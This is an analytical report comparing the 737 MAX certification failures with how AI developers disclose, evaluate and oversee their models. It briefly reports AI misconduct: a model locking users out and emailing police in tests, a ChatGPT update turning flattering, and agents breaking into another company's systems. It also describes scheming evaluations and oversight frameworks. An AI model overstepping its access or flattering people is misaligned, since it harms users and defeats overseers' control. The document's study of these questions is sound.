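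Boeing resolved the group's concerns about the six systems, but the group did not learn about the stronger MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but those who approved the level of training did not (AINonline, 2020). The official who approved removing MCAS from the manuals told investigators the same (Insurance Journal, 2020).

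JATR concluded that the board lacked information and had no way of knowing that it was missing. JATR members suggested telling training evaluators about every difference between two related aircraft, whether or not engineers think it matters for safety. The evaluators would then hear about a system even if engineers misjudged it, as Boeing's did.

The AEG might not have required a simulator even if it had known, since it had dropped similar concerns about other systems. But it was responsible for asking what pilots would see when MCAS went wrong, and knowing would have given it a reason to ask.

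### Knowing the remedy but not the cause

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, explained the omission to Congress in October 2019, saying the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft rather than teach them the details of each system. A shorter manual can be more useful in an emergency than a complete one, and Boeing expected a false MCAS activation to look like a runaway stabilizer, which has the same checklist whatever the cause.

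On January 30, 2019, after the first crash and less than six weeks before the second, Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training material were still valid.

The flight from Denpasar to Jakarta is the best evidence for Boeing's view, since its crew didn't know about MCAS but used the cutout switches and landed safely. But they were slow to realize that the aircraft was trimming itself, and KNKT suggested that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for the older speed trim system, which moves the stabilizer more slowly. If the manual had explained that a bad AOA reading could cause both the stick shaker and the nose-down trim, the Denpasar crew might also have told the engineers in Jakarta about the stick shaker and the cutout switches.

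A description of MCAS could have given the crew of Lion Air flight 610 another way to recover, by explaining why the automatic nose-down trim stopped while the flaps were extended.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 were better informed. Besides the instructions about the cutout switches, Boeing had sent airlines a message describing MCAS on November 10, 2018. But the crew used the switches before trimming the nose back up, and someone later returned the switches to normal. The crew knew to use the switches, but apparently didn't know when to use them or what would happen if they returned them to normal.

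Boeing's approach can work if pilots can recognize the failure from its symptoms and the remedy works whenever they apply it, but neither was true of a false MCAS activation. JATR likewise concluded that pilots are unlikely to be aware of a system their manuals omit, and may not recognize its failure or know how to respond. In October 2019 John Hamilton, a chief engineer at Boeing, told Congress that the company now understood that pilots wanted more information and that it would add this to the manuals.

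### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility in a deferred prosecution agreement, which let it avoid a trial if it met certain conditions. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines.

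Prosecutors also charged Forkner, whose lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of wire fraud, although Boeing had admitted that its employees deceived the FAA. No other jury has heard a case against any of those employees.

*United States v. The Boeing Company*, the Department of Justice's public record of the case, covers the later history. In October 2022 the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled that relatives of people killed in the crashes were crime victims, because Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed them. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal on December 5, partly because of its terms for selecting an independent monitor.

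On May 29, 2025, the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement instead, and on November 6 O'Connor dismissed the charge. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures.

Some of the families appealed, but a three-judge Fifth Circuit panel ruled against them on March 31, 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*). The judges held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so nobody could still challenge it. They also found that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately in 2025, and that the court had no power to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. The families' lawyer objected that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now said it came too late (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, The Volokh Conspiracy,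 2026). In April, the families asked the full court to review the decision (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026).

The accident investigations don't support the judges' narrow explanation that pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS caused the crashes. Even if the pilots had known all about MCAS, one faulty angle-of-attack vane could still have caused it to push the aircraft into a dive.

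Civil cases have continued separately. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports an award to the family of a UN engineer killed on flight 302. Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, reports that Naoise Connolly Ryan, the widow named in the appeal, heard Boeing admit full responsibility for that crash in open court in August 2026.

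### What companies that deploy AI are told

A business that builds a product on someone else's AI model is in a similar position to an airline. It depends on the developer for information about the model, and its staff and customers depend on the business to pass that information on. The main public document is usually a system card, in which the developer describes how it tested the model and what it found.

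| What an operator needs | What a crew manual should provide | What AI developers usually provide |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures | The signs of each failure and the checklist for it | Test results, often without advice on what to do |
| Conditions of use | Limits on speed, altitude, weight and so on | Usage policies, mostly about prohibited purposes |
| Notice of changes | Revisions and bulletins | Release notes and dated model versions, with varying detail about behavior |
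| How to stop it | The switches to use, and when | Controls in some products, but little about what remains to be repaired |

Some system cards contain warnings that would fit well in a manual. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 warned that the model could take drastic action if it had access to a computer's command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and instructions to take initiative. In tests it locked users out of systems and emailed the press and police. Anthropic advised caution with such instructions. An operator could act on this warning but would have to find it in a document of more than 100 pages.

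*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 AI agents and found that 25 disclosed no results from internal safety testing. Their developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but customers can't use those results.

Whether a developer considers a model new can also determine what it publishes about that model. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it said the model was not at the frontier and would not get its own system card. Boeing had similarly described MCAS as an addition to an existing system. OpenAI may have been right that GPT-4.1 created no major new dangers, but a company switching to it still needed to know how it behaved differently from the previous model.

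### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the equivalent of a crew manual, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Developers must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous, planned changes and human oversight measures. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, which were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026.

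Under a different duty, in force since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The Act's list of required information covers intended tasks, usage policies, technical requirements and training data, but has no separate entry for known failures or for how to stop a system. A developer could complete the list and still leave out what an operator most needs, though it might then fail the broader duty.

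California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must state the model's intended uses and any restrictions. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as the risk of an event that kills more than 50 people. An accounting firm would learn little from these disclosures about how often a model misreads invoices.

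Developers can reasonably object to telling operators everything about how an AI model fails. Publishing a request that defeats the model's safeguards helps people misuse it, whereas explaining to pilots how an angle-of-attack vane fails doesn't make vanes fail more often. Developers can keep the request private and still describe the type of failure, its warning signs and the right response. Most ordinary errors, such as deleting the wrong file, don't need to be kept secret.

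### Changes and stopping

A manual is useful only while it matches the system. OpenAI expected its April 2025 ChatGPT update to have a subtle effect, so it did not announce the change in advance. The update made the model too flattering, and OpenAI later called the lack of notice a mistake and promised to tell users about subtle updates too. Businesses that use a model through a programming interface can often choose a fixed, dated version, but they have to test again when the developer retires it.

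An AI developer may not know every way an update has changed a model's behavior, so it may be unable to keep a promise to announce every change. Boeing could have described the new MCAS in a sentence because it had chosen the new numbers itself. An AI developer can at least run the same tests on the old and new versions, publish the results, including those that got worse, and say which uses it has not tested.

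Instructions for stopping an agent need to cover what happens afterward. The cutout switches on flight 302 stopped MCAS but did not leave the aircraft in a safe state. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, lets a user interrupt a task or take over the browser. The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, requiring that people be able to halt them "in a safe state".

Suppose a company stops an agent halfway through moving customer records to a new database. Some records may be in both databases and others in neither, while another program continues to send orders to the old one. Staff need to know whether to resume the task, reverse it or switch off the other program first. The company can find out by stopping the agent at several points during a trial with copied data and recording what staff had to repair each time.

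## Letting the manufacturer certify its own design

Boeing employees did most of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, including the review of safety documents for MCAS. The FAA has relied on this practice, called delegation, for more than 50 years. After the crashes, investigators disagreed about whether delegation itself was at fault or the FAA had supervised it badly.

### How delegation works

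US law allows the FAA to delegate testing, inspection and other matters related to issuing a certificate to a qualified private person, and to withdraw the delegation at any time. The FAA created its current scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2005 and finished introducing it four years later. For a new airliner, it works as follows:

1. The FAA authorizes the manufacturer to perform certain certification functions.
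2. The manufacturer forms an ODA unit from its own employees. During the 737 MAX project, these employees were called authorized representatives.
3. The FAA decides which certification tasks to keep and which to give to the unit. It can change this division later.
4. The manufacturer's engineers produce evidence that the design complies with each rule.
5. A representative examines the evidence and decides whether it is good enough. For tasks that the FAA has kept, an FAA specialist does this.
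6. The FAA reviews the representatives' work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issues the type certificate itself.

Delegation is therefore stricter than self-assessment by AI developers, who can generally release a model without a regulator's prior approval.

The FAA intended to delegate the approval of well-understood, low-risk designs so that its own staff could concentrate on new or safety-critical ones. On that principle, it should have reviewed MCAS itself. But this works only if someone recognizes that a function is new, and Boeing had described MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

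### Who the representatives worked for

Before ODA, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Many worked for manufacturers, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. Under ODA, Boeing itself appointed, paid and managed about 1,500 representatives, with little FAA involvement.

Boeing's managers and advisors stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the FAA. JATR found that representatives could contact the FAA's oversight office directly only with technical questions about a documented method of showing compliance. A representative with a broader concern about a design had no easy way to raise it with the FAA.

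A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both schemes told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The FAA could still remove a representative, but it rarely did. In one case before ODA, the FAA refused to renew an engineer's appointment more than three years after it first had concerns about his work.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA had already found that some people at Boeing who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company's interests instead. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing agreed that the people in the top two positions in its ODA program would not advocate for the company.

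### How much of the work Boeing approved

In July 2019 *The New York Times* reported, citing an FAA official, that by 2018 the agency was letting Boeing certify 96% of its own work. The FAA had already approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017, though people often quote the figure as if it described that plane. The Transportation Department's inspector general gives a similar figure for 2018, when four US aircraft manufacturers together approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

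The House Committee gives figures for the 737 MAX itself:

| Date | Tasks delegated to Boeing | Total tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 28 | 87 | 32% |
| November 2016 | 79 | 91 | 87% |

JATR counted certification plans and found that the FAA had initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of them to Boeing. It did not review other manufacturers exhaustively, but it observed that the FAA does not seem to delegate acceptance of such plans widely.

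These percentages don't measure how important the delegated work was. A routine test of a cabin fitting and a safety assessment of the flight controls could each count as one activity, so a regulator could delegate 90% of the activities and still keep every safety-critical one. On the 737 MAX, however, the FAA first kept some safety-critical areas, including the system safety documents related to MCAS, and later delegated them to Boeing.

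### An oversight office with two jobs

The FAA supervised Boeing through its Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office in Seattle, which had to assess the tasks the FAA had kept as well as oversee Boeing's representatives. JATR reported that the office had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. The inspector general's count was slightly lower. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, more than 60 for each engineer in the office.

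The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft program, and some were new engineers with limited experience. JATR concluded that the shortage may have left too few FAA specialists working on the 737 MAX, and that some of the office's engineers knew little about key technical aspects of the program.

A shortage of experienced engineers at the FAA can weaken both its decisions about what to delegate and its oversight of the delegated work. If no experienced engineer is available for a difficult task, the FAA may delegate it for that reason and not because the risk is low. Its own engineers then learn less about the design, which makes it harder for them to judge whether Boeing's representatives did the work well.

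The FAA had received several warnings. In 2015, the inspector general found that the agency had no adequate way to decide how many staff it needed to oversee delegation, and that the agency's findings were often about minor matters such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, unions representing its engineers and inspectors wrote that the Boeing office was focused on meeting the company's certification needs and put few resources into oversight. They argued that expecting a company under financial pressure to always make the right finding "contradicts human nature".

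### What the FAA knew about MCAS

Boeing left the March 2016 redesign of MCAS out of the certification plans, and the FAA test pilots who knew about it did not tell other FAA offices. According to the House Committee, the staff of the FAA's Boeing oversight office who should have known did not learn about it until after the Lion Air crash. They therefore supervised Boeing's approval of MCAS with an outdated understanding of the design.

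In February 2016 a Boeing representative complained by email that some Boeing groups gave the FAA detailed plans for testing and certification while others gave none. The representative had no confidence that the FAA understood what it was accepting or rejecting, and called this a "crisis in confidence".

JATR concluded that the FAA's limited awareness and involvement had left it unable to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on MCAS was adequate.

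Keeping the review of the MCAS documents at the FAA would not necessarily have solved the problem, because an FAA engineer would have read the same outdated descriptions. But an engineer who had followed MCAS from the start might have asked why it relied on one sensor, and would have had a reason to ask for updates after the flight tests. The FAA needed both the authority to decide and enough contact with the design to notice when it changed.

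### Why the representatives did not report their concerns

Boeing's representatives were closer to the design and knew about several of its problems. According to the House Committee, they did not tell the FAA about the plan to play down MCAS as a new function, the test pilot's trouble with trim in 2016, the ten-second simulator run or the inoperative AOA disagree alert.

Generally, no specific rule required representatives to report such concerns. Their task was to decide whether the evidence showed compliance. When Boeing's engineers concluded that the test pilot's experience in 2016 did not violate a requirement, the representative who had questioned it had no formal finding to send to the FAA.

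In some of these cases, colleagues explained the concern away, which is a different problem from managers pressuring representatives. Even an honest representative with complete protection from retaliation could have accepted the explanation, especially after working with those colleagues for years. A regulator therefore needs to hear about serious concerns even when the manufacturer believes it has resolved them.

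### The 2016 survey on undue pressure

In November 2016, while Boeing was completing the 737 MAX's certification, it surveyed its representatives. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee.

The committee states the first result more strongly in its list of findings, where it writes that 39% of Boeing's representatives said they had *experienced* undue pressure. But someone may perceive potential pressure either because a manager has demanded an approval or because they think a tight schedule might lead to such a demand. The percentages also cover only those who answered, who may have been more worried than their colleagues, or less worried if the most fearful stayed silent.

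Even on the milder reading, more than a quarter of respondents feared the consequences of reporting pressure, so Boeing and the FAA could not treat a low number of complaints as reassuring. Michael Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who led the 737 MAX program, told the committee's staff that they knew about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue. JATR also heard of signs of undue pressure on representatives and linked them to conflicting priorities.

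The FAA was relying on people who did not all feel free to refuse approval, though this evidence does not show that a manager forced a representative to approve MCAS.

### Was delegation itself to blame?

The House Committee's Democratic majority concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that the representatives had inherent conflicts of interest. It also accused the FAA of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. As evidence, it cited cases in which senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists, including disputes over the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

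A survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020 gave the accusation some support. Among respondents from the aircraft certification service, 54% said the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately, and 56% said external pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only about a quarter of the 7,147 safety staff responded, so these figures may not represent the rest. Respondents also gave some positive answers, with 71% saying their immediate manager supported safety.

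Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican, and his colleagues dismissed the majority's report as partisan and said Congress should follow the recommendations of experts instead. In January 2020, the Transportation Department's special committee had described delegation as well controlled and good for safety, and had recommended that the FAA continue to use it.

Delegation lets the FAA rely on Boeing's engineers, who know the company's products better than any outsider. It also saves staff and money. In March 2019 the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*, published that October, notes that European regulators use similar methods and that Congress had supported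 ODA. Lawmakers wanted faster certification partly because they expected new technology to make flying safer.

The worldwide rate of fatal airliner accidents fell from about 4.2 per million flights in 1977 to less than 0.4 in 2017. This does not show that delegation was safe, because pilot training, engines, navigation and accident investigation were also improving. The House Committee thought the good safety record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

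JATR took a position between the two sides, holding that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator is sufficiently involved and supervises it well, conditions the FAA had not met for MCAS. In its fifth recommendation, JATR asked the FAA to make sure its Boeing oversight office had enough experienced specialists, so that a staff shortage would not determine which tasks the agency kept. It also asked the FAA to check that Boeing's representatives could work without undue pressure and talk to the agency's engineers without fear of punishment.

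JATR's view fits the evidence best. The main failures on MCAS were that the FAA delegated a safety-critical task to Boeing and did not understand what it was delegating. Ending delegation would address the conflict of interest, but it would not by itself give the FAA experienced engineers or current documents. It would also do little about regulatory capture, because moving more decisions from Boeing to the FAA may not change the outcome if senior FAA officials favor Boeing over their own specialists.

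However, adequate oversight is hard to achieve. A regulator that depends on a company's knowledge may not be able to tell when its oversight has become inadequate, as happened to the FAA with MCAS.

### What the 2020 act changed

Despite their dispute over the report, Democrats and Republicans on the House Committee worked together on a bill to reform certification. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed how it works:

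| Problem on the 737 MAX | Change in the act |
|---|---|
| Boeing appointed representatives with little FAA involvement. | The FAA must approve the people a manufacturer selects. |
| Representatives could not easily talk to FAA specialists. | Representatives can communicate directly with FAA staff, and the FAA assigns safety advisors to them. |
| Some representatives perceived undue pressure. | Supervisors at airliner manufacturers break the law if they interfere with a representative's work. |
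| The oversight office did not know about the stronger MCAS. | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information and report later changes. This covers systems that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command. |
| Boeing's safety assessment relied on untested assumptions about pilots. | The FAA must check assumptions about human factors before it delegates certain findings and safety reviews. |

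The act also requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks across the company.

The disclosure rule is probably the most relevant to MCAS. It would have required Boeing to tell the FAA about the 2016 redesign whether or not Boeing thought the change affected the hazard rating. But a manufacturer can disclose a change without explaining why it is dangerous, so the FAA still needs engineers who can recognize the danger.

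### Did the act reduce the pressure?

In February 2021, two months after Congress passed the act, the inspector general reported that engineers in the Boeing office still struggled to balance certification with oversight. He also found that Boeing's ODA structure did not make its representatives independent enough. These findings came too early to count against the act, but later results can be compared with them.

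The act required a panel of outside experts to review manufacturers' safety cultures and ODA units. The panel reported on Boeing in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. It found that Boeing's reorganization of its ODA unit's management had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through decisions about pay and whom to furlough first.

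In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit pressured a representative to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the representative had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

This case shows that pressure continued for years after Congress prohibited it. It is also mildly encouraging, because the representative reached an unwelcome conclusion and the FAA found out about the pressure. One case cannot show whether pressure has become less common. To measure that, Boeing would need to repeat the 2016 survey with the same questions and publish the response rate with the answers.

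### The long certification of the MAX 7 and MAX 10

The shortest and longest versions of the 737 MAX were the main tests of the new rules. The FAA had certified the MAX 8 less than five years after Boeing applied. It approved the MAX 7, the shortest version, on August 3, 2026, after a review that it said took almost a decade (FAA, 2026). AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) attributes much of the delay to requirements in the legislation that followed the crashes.

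The FAA says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on the MAX 7's flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. These are the areas in which it had failed to understand MCAS. It also appears to have examined Boeing's documents more critically. In October 2022, Reuters reported that the agency had asked Boeing to reassess some MAX 7 safety documents because they lacked information about human factors assumptions in catastrophic failures. The FAA had not made Boeing address the same gap in its assessment of MCAS.

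The FAA approved the MAX 10 on October 20, 2026. The test program included 976 flights and more than 2,060 flight hours, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026). *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act.

However, the act had also set a deadline after which new airliners would need a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacks. Boeing missed the deadline for both versions, and Congress exempted them in December 2022. Air Data News' *FAA to review Boeing 737 MAX 10 crew alerting system* explains that the exemption gave Boeing time to develop an alternative, which includes a "synthetic" angle-of-attack value estimated from other data.

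Congress required safety improvements in return for the exemption. Ryan reports that every 737 receiving its first airworthiness certificate from October 2027 must have the improved AOA system and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have until October 2029 to update the 737 MAX aircraft already in service. With these changes, a crew with a faulty AOA vane would have a third source of AOA information and could turn off the stick shaker.

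The length of these reviews is weak evidence that the act improved certification. Some of the delay came from a separate problem with the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the surrounding structure. Boeing found this problem in 2023, after MAX aircraft with the same system had been carrying passengers for years. In January 2024, it withdrew a request that would have allowed the MAX 7 to be certified before the problem was fixed.

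The FAA's demands for design changes and more analysis are better evidence than the delay, because they show its specialists questioning Boeing's work. But most public information about the agency's involvement comes from the FAA itself. An independent auditor could compare a sample of Boeing's safety assessments with the FAA's comments and check which comments led to changes.

### What the FAA gave back in July 2026

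On July 17, 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, starting July 20. The agency had taken over this work for the 737 MAX in 2019 because of the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems.

These certificates cover individual aircraft, so the decision did not let Boeing approve a new design or a function such as MCAS. Before the FAA approved the MAX 10, Airways pointed out that Boeing still needed a design approval before any customer's MAX 10 could receive an airworthiness certificate. The two approvals are easy to confuse. Even the House Committee's report states at one point that the 737 MAX received its "airworthiness certificate" in March 2017, when the FAA had approved the design.

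The July decision matters for production defects, such as missing bolts, damaged wiring and parts that do not match the drawings.

The FAA returned the authority in stages. In September 2025, the FAA (2025) said that it and Boeing would issue certificates in alternating weeks for some aircraft. Over the next eight months, the agency's findings on production quality were similar whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. It concluded that Boeing could safely do the work and that FAA inspectors would be more useful earlier in production. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA had also been raising its limit on 737 MAX production, from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

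Because Boeing and the FAA inspected aircraft in alternating weeks, their results could be compared directly, which gave much better evidence than a promise to improve. But Boeing's staff knew about the comparison and may have been unusually careful. Even if the results were similar, both groups could have missed defects. The FAA was issuing all 737 MAX airworthiness certificates in 2023, when Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines aircraft that lost a panel in flight the following January. Investigators found that the bolts that should have held the panel were missing, which an inspector could not have seen at the end of production without removing the cabin lining.

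The FAA could test delegated design work by having its own engineers repeat a random sample of the findings without seeing the representatives' conclusions, then comparing the results. It could not test the work by alternating weeks, because it approves each design only once. The FAA engineers would need the current design and test data as well as Boeing's certification documents. Otherwise, both groups could rely on the same outdated description and reach the same wrong answer.

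## AI developers assessing their own models

Boeing's representatives judged the 737 MAX against the FAA's rules, and the FAA issued the certificate. At an AI company, employees judge a new model against thresholds the company wrote, and the company's leaders decide whether to release it. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators a closer view of this work, and six companies agreed with the White House to hire auditors.

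### How OpenAI decides to release a model

OpenAI's main policy on severe risks is its Preparedness Framework. Under the version issued in April 2025, a release decision goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI sets the thresholds. It tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and defines a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. At the Critical level it needs them during development too.
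2. OpenAI's staff test the model and report on its capabilities and safeguards.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees, reviews the reports and recommends what to do.
4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.
5. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, oversees the decision.
6. OpenAI writes and publishes the system card.

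Only the committee in step 5 is independent of the chief executive. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, on terms that gave this committee the power to halt a release even if the model met the company's own thresholds. The committee's members still depend largely on OpenAI's staff for information.

OpenAI can also change the standard. Under the 2025 framework, it can adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Boeing had no similar power to relax FAA rules if Airbus ignored them.

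A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers further risks, such as large-scale manipulation of public opinion and people losing control of a model. OpenAI writes there that it "may" assess risks at any point in a model's life, which leaves the timing to the company.

Outside groups do some of the testing. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes tests Apollo ran for the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo tested the model for strategic deception, sabotage and "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Apollo, which specializes in such behavior, compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions. OpenAI describes outside evaluations as a supplement to its own tests under the Preparedness Framework. Apollo's results can influence OpenAI's decision to release a model, but OpenAI doesn't need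 Apollo's approval.

Developers also use a model long before they release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate controls for research, for use inside the company and for public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That problem arose much earlier in development. Aircraft manufacturers also fly prototypes before certification, but with test crews and no passengers, whereas an AI developer's staff may give an unreleased model real work.

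### Comparison with aircraft delegation

Delegation under the FAA's ODA scheme has five features that a reader can look for in AI development:

| Feature | Delegation to an aircraft manufacturer | Self-assessment by a US AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Binding standards | The FAA writes the design rules. | The developer writes the thresholds. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. |
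| Approval before use | No airline can carry passengers until the FAA has approved the design. | No regulator has to approve a release. |
| Duty to the regulator | Representatives make findings for the FAA, and the manufacturer must disclose safety-critical information. | Employees work for the developer. California requires reports of serious incidents and summaries of some risk assessments. |
| Protected channels for staff | Representatives can talk directly to FAA specialists, and supervisors break the law if they interfere. | Company policies prohibit retaliation, and California law protects some staff who report a catastrophic danger. |
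| Power to revoke | The FAA can remove a representative or take back the work. | There is no delegation to take back. California can seek fines. |

Some entries in the middle column date only from the 2020 act, so they describe a stronger system than the one that certified MCAS.

OpenAI's protection for staff who raise concerns is good by the industry's standards. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* treats AI safety concerns as a separate category from misconduct and prohibits retaliation, and the company runs an anonymous reporting line. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for companies to publish such policies, judged OpenAI's the most comprehensive among leading AI companies.

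An employee at an AI developer who has a technical concern has no equivalent of an FAA specialist to contact outside the company. OpenAI names four government bodies that employees have a right to contact: the National Labor Relations Board, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California attorney general's office. None of them certifies AI models. An engineer who thought a test was too easy would have to explain the problem to lawyers who had never seen the test.

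### Does it matter that nobody delegated the work?

AI self-assessment is legally weaker than delegation because no authority has delegated anything to the developers. The FAA can take a task back from Boeing because the task was originally the FAA's. If OpenAI skipped a test, no US agency would have to run it instead.

California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer ignores the framework it has published. However, the developer chooses what to promise in the framework, so the threat of a fine gives it a reason to promise less. The European Commission also has powers over models already on the market.

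The MCAS case shows that a regulator's legal power achieves little without knowledge. The FAA could have withheld the 737 MAX's certificate, but its Boeing office did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. Delegation can also mislead people about whose judgment they are relying on. Airlines and foreign regulators relied on the FAA's certificate, which presented findings by Boeing's employees as the judgment of the US government. An AI developer's system card does not mislead people in this way, because it carries only the developer's name.

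The lack of an authority matters most when someone disagrees with the company. An FAA engineer who rejects Boeing's evidence can hold up a certificate if the agency's managers support the decision, while an outside evaluator who rejects an AI developer's evidence can publish an objection if the contract allows it. Self-assessment is therefore less effective than certification at making a company act. Whether it is also worse at finding dangers depends on who examines the model and how much access they have.

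### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team had six members, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic could not veto what they published. It could still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

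METR had been trying since August to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. This matters for safety because faster development leaves less time to study each model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

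METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely. However, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

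Anthropic assessed the risks from automated R&D in a Risk Report published in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the Risk Report also differed, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as large but less than double. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

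The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. An engineer would give a similar impression by reporting only that a part met its limit of one failure per 100,000 hours, after calculating a rate of 0.99 with a wide margin of error.

A small team found a gap between what Anthropic knew and what it had published, and was able to report it, which is fairly good evidence that outside access is useful. An earlier review also had an effect. After reviewing Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version as the two had discussed. METR could not have required Anthropic to change a threshold or delay a model in either case.

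### OpenAI's embedded assessors

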